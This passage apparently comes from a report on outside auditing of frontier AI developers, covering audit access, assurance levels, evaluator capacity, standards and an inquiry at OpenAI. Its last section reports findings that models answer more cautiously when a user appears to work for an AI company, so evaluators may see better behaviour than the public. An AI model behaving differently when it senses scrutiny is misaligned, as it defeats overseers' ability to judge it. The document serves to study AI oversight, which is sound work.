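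The platform audits contain more detail, because Article 37 requires auditors to describe their methods. Google (2025) published a non-confidential version of the Google Play audit, which gives a separate verdict on each clause and distinguishes faults Google had already fixed from those it had not. A second auditor would still need the internal records behind the verdicts. In its response to BDO's audit, X (2025) says that one duty needed no further measures because BDO had acknowledged that X had "defined processes in place". A reader cannot check that without seeing the processes.

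Outsiders could still replicate some findings by testing the platform themselves. Zornetta (2026) considers how the audits work alongside the Digital Services Act's other transparency tools, including researchers' access to data. The Commission fined X for obstructing this access. The obstruction also weakened an independent check on X's auditors.

A medical device's technical file is confidential, so nobody outside could repeat the notified body's assessment. But a laboratory can buy an implant and analyse the gel without the manufacturer's help, and one such test could have revealed the fraud that the notified body missed in eight announced visits to PIP.

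## How outside evaluators work with frontier developers: surveys and case reports

Frontier developers decide which outsiders may test their unreleased models, for how long and with what access. Most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer. The few who get more have usually had days or weeks to use it.

Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from people who take part in them. The fullest survey is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate frontier models. Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage and colleagues relied on their own experience where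 they found no published source. They know contracts that outsiders never see, but they would gain from a larger market for audits.

### Access and contracts in January 2026

In the deepest private arrangements that Brundage and colleagues knew of, evaluators could read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and use versions trained not to refuse requests. They also saw some internal documents, interviewed one staff member and received private assurances from the company. They rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internals.

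Evaluators seldom got a model more than a few weeks before launch, and they lost part of that time to faults in the service. Some bugs appeared only after a test had run for hours. Developers also capped the number of requests, or made earlier results useless by updating the model partway through the evaluation. Many would not promise to keep an evaluator's questions out of training data, so an evaluator that used its best questions risked being unable to use them to test the next model.

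Evaluators and developers negotiate each contract separately and in confidence, and regulators rarely see the terms. Developers' reports on new models may mention outside testers without naming them, as Google DeepMind's often do. Nobody else can then ask those testers what they were allowed to do.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate" to confirm their own safety claims, add independence and bring in missing expertise. The developer judges when outside assessment is appropriate.

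Outside evaluators mostly test models for dangerous knowledge, hacking ability and deception. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture and no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release.

### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test and a two-year investigation can both produce a report called an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much the auditor could rule out. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

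| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could catch | Cost | Feasible from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through a research interface; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
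| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Checks on the hardware; surprise inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

If a developer says it has disclosed all its large models, an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's word for it. An AAL-2 auditor sees some records of how the company used its computers, but these records could omit a hidden training run. An AAL-3 auditor accounts for all the computing power, and an AAL-4 auditor also checks that nobody has tampered with the machines that keep the records.

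Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. The minimum is affordable, since even $600,000 is only 0.12% of $500 million in annual revenue.

The levels are useful because they attach a warning to a favourable result. But they combine requirements that could be set separately. The auditor's pay must come from someone other than the company only at AAL-3. The auditors in Gujarat had a simple job and still misreported when the factories chose and paid them, so there is a good case for separate funding at the lower levels too.

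An audit under the Illinois act also fits the scale badly. The auditor can see all reasonably necessary documents, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but has no clear right to use the model, which even AAL-1 assumes.

### How many people can do this work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In June 2026 Europe appointed 60 independent experts, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

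The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a much larger figure, estimating that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in Britain alone, at more than 524 companies. That count covers the whole market, and third-party firms are a fairly small part of it. Someone skilled at checking hiring software for bias may not know how to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. A law requiring outside audits of hiring tools could draw on the larger group, while the Illinois audit depends mostly on the smaller one.

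Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. By that standard, even a specialist evaluator like METR could not staff a full audit of one frontier developer without outside help. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from other organisations, which is more realistic but makes one body responsible for work it may not fully understand.

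### Britain's choice to certify people first

To raise the quality of AI assurance, the UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying particular processes such as a bias audit, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with the professionals.

The UK government has postponed accreditation because it considers the market too new and too varied. An accreditation body needs general requirements to hold firms to, and it is hard to write one set that suits both a firm that tests chatbots and one that reviews a bank's paperwork. The technical standards are also unfinished. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, and the government finds their quality hard to judge.

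Certifying a process raises similar problems. Firms often combine several methods for one client, and a certificate could lead people to think that experts agree on a method when they do not. Certification can also be slow. Under an established scheme for security products, approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost deterred many firms.

The government therefore set up a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, list the skills an assessor needs, and map the information clients should provide. Assessors had complained that clients withheld information, sometimes to protect trade secrets and sometimes because they did not know what was needed. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the technology trade association techUK, reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the certification work and techUK leads the industry advisory group.

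Certifying individual assessors first makes sense while nobody agrees on the tests, because a skilled assessor can adapt, unlike a fixed procedure. But a well-qualified assessor may work for a company that gets half its income from one client, and only a check on the company would reveal that. Accrediting companies covers impartiality as well as competence, so by starting with individuals, Britain has postponed the step that deals most directly with independence.

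Work on some accreditation continues. UKAS is developing a scheme for firms that certify AI management systems under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, rather than firms that test models.

### A standard from the evaluators

Eight organisations, all in the United States or Britain, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on standards for their own work. The founders include METR, Transluce, AVERI, the research institute RAND, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

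The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. In summarising them, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators must be able to ask the model open-ended questions and, ideally, to examine its internals. They need enough time and computing power to explore, because surprising answers often call for unplanned tests. They must also control what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

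These conditions give an evaluator a standard to cite when a developer offers only three days and a fixed list of questions. The standard's weakness is that the Forum cannot make a developer accept it. An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but the developer may then choose a less demanding evaluator or skip outside evaluation. The standard would have more force if a regulator adopted it, or if all the well-known evaluators refused to work on weaker terms.

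### Contributing to a test without running it

AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have some access. Adan and colleagues studied who gets that access by examining 12 projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. They separated control over an evaluation's design from control over the computers, data, funding and model access it needs.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
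| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders, or both together | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in the two cases assessed |
| An African team | Outsiders, or no models were run | 5 | Partial in the three that ran models |
| An African team | The same team, at least in part | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

Teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for resources had partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The sample is also small, so the individual cases are more informative than the totals.

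Independence did not always depend on money. SAfriSenti, a South African language project, had no outside funding but reached high independence with university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. That study ran on a single consumer graphics card, but no African institution designed it or did the analysis.

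The same division appears among governments. The international network behind the best-practice guidance for outside evaluators has ten member institutes and has published three joint tests of AI models. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the leading institutes ran them and scored the results with their own tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the reports don't show that they could have rerun the test.

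Poverty does not fully explain this, since Canada also has no documented role in running models in any of the three tests, while Australia ran models itself in two. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That would cost little compared with building a new institute, and it would let a second country check the first one's results.

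Five of the 12 projects measured what models could do in African languages. None of them documents access to a company's proprietary model before release, so their findings about such models came too late to affect launch decisions.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and asked METR to review it. METR assessed Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, which included test results, information on how the company used the models and descriptions of the safeguards.

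METR also read an unredacted version, so it could state publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, which ordinary readers could not judge. This kind of review is useful and takes little effort. It lets a company protect its secrets while giving the public an outside party's word that the redacted passages do not hide the main problem.

Brundage and colleagues, whose co-authors include METR staff, consider this one of the first audits at AAL-1. METR worked mostly from material that Anthropic had prepared, and an AAL-1 review cannot detect deliberate concealment or a gap between what the documents describe and what staff do. On payment, Brundage and colleagues report only that evaluators generally rely on a mixture of donations and fees from AI companies.

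Two reviews of OpenAI's work had similar strengths and limits. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss, outside reviewers read drafts of its risk assessment and recommended changes. Seeing drafts meant they could influence the assessment before the release, which reviewers of a finished report cannot do. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how risks might grow over time, relying partly on what OpenAI privately told it about its expectations, which METR could not verify.

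By May 2026 METR had much more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Access to internal models had been one of the main gaps in the January survey. All four companies still took part voluntarily and could decline next time.

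### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's already released models and published the results. Few small evaluators can match a rival developer's private tests, computing power and staff who know how such models go wrong. A rival also does not depend on fees from the company whose models it tests.

When two developers evaluate each other's models, their independence is still doubtful. Each gains if the other looks bad, but each also has a reason to be polite because the other is reporting on its models. These pressures may partly cancel out, though a reader cannot tell which was stronger. Trade secrets also limit these evaluations, because a developer has more to lose by showing its training data or weights to a rival than to a nonprofit.

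An exchange like this is useful for sharing testing methods and catching faults that one company's tests miss, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The models were already on sale, and a company that wanted to hide problems could decline to take part.

### Testing by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. Brundage and colleagues cite these tests as examples of unusually deep access, which in some cases included chains of thought and internal documents. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs the developers' money.

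Government evaluators need a developer's cooperation because developers take part voluntarily. CAISI also has far fewer resources than the British institute, and governments struggle to hire and keep people whom AI companies want to employ. Brundage and colleagues conclude that private auditors should carry out most assessments under public supervision. Several of them work for such auditors, but the staff numbers support their argument.

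Government testers publish little about particular models. Even the British institute, which shares more than most, releases only a limited amount. Some secrecy about ways to bypass safeguards is reasonable, but the public then learns about the test mainly from the developer's own report. Developers also often change a system after launch without letting outsiders test it again.

### The August 2026 inquiry at OpenAI

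After the incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to an outside assessment by METR. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

METR had already described what a full investigation of this kind would need. The Decoder summarises that proposal, which makes it possible to compare what METR wanted with what it got:

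| | METR's proposal for a full investigation | The inquiry at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days, with three researchers |
| Questions | How far the misbehaviour went and what in training caused it | Seven questions agreed in advance |
| Models | Run every model involved | No queries to the main model |

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, harmful or not.

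The inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web. That amount alone falls within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. The researchers spent the credits on a model from the same family as one under investigation, and models can be lenient when grading answers from their own family. Repeating a sample of the work with another company's model would have been a sensible check.

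The three researchers made up between 6% and 14% of METR's staff by the January estimate, which is a large commitment. If two such incidents happened in the same month, METR might only be able to take on one.

### Independent, or better than nothing?

The case against calling this inquiry independent is that OpenAI had a say in the questions, supplied the workplace and computing power, withheld the main model and could edit the report. Under Adan and colleagues' scheme, an evaluator that relies on a provider's credits has only partial control over its resources, even if it writes its own conclusions. The inquiry also failed to meet several of AEF-1's conditions, most obviously the freedom to decide what to test.

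METR had argued for accepting such limits before the inquiry began. A full investigation takes a long time, and a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. Three researchers with access to records can check a company's account against them, which nobody outside the company could otherwise do. If METR had refused, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's description of events and whatever Hugging Face could reconstruct from its side.

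Limited access was better than none here, but how much better depends on the finding. The access terms could only help OpenAI, so any criticism the researchers still arrived at deserves a good deal of trust. A favourable finding deserves less, because an eighth question, or access to the model they could not query, might have produced evidence against it.

The main danger is that a short inquiry replaces a long one. Once a report exists, the company can say that outsiders have investigated, and the public loses interest. A developer could reduce that risk by committing in advance to a second stage with access to the models. The published terms at least let readers see how narrow the inquiry was, which most of the contracts in the January survey do not allow.

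### Outside evaluators who stay

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement, in which embedded evaluators would check whether frontier companies were keeping a promise to slow down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found, as Krywko reports.

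In principle, evaluators who stay for months avoid several faults of the six-day inquiry, because they can follow up a surprising answer and get to know the people involved. Chiodo considers the people more important than the files, and thinks an auditor who receives a million documents is no better off than one who receives none.

He also expects evaluators to become reluctant to criticise the company if they have desks and badges there and join the staff for Friday drinks. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the plan a recipe for "cultural capture".

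Both also distrust the rule on redactions. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This rule is better than OpenAI's, but "proprietary" can cover a great deal, and removing the evidence for a finding can make it less convincing. METR's earlier review suggests a partial remedy, which is to have someone independent read the full text and state publicly whether each redaction was fair. That person should not be one of the embedded evaluators, because they would be judging the company that hosts their employer.

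A final difficulty is that models can behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. In August, Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent user. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator working inside a developer's systems could look like an employee and so see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

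Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Embedded evaluators could address both points by running their own tests inside the company and repeating some of them through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot identify.
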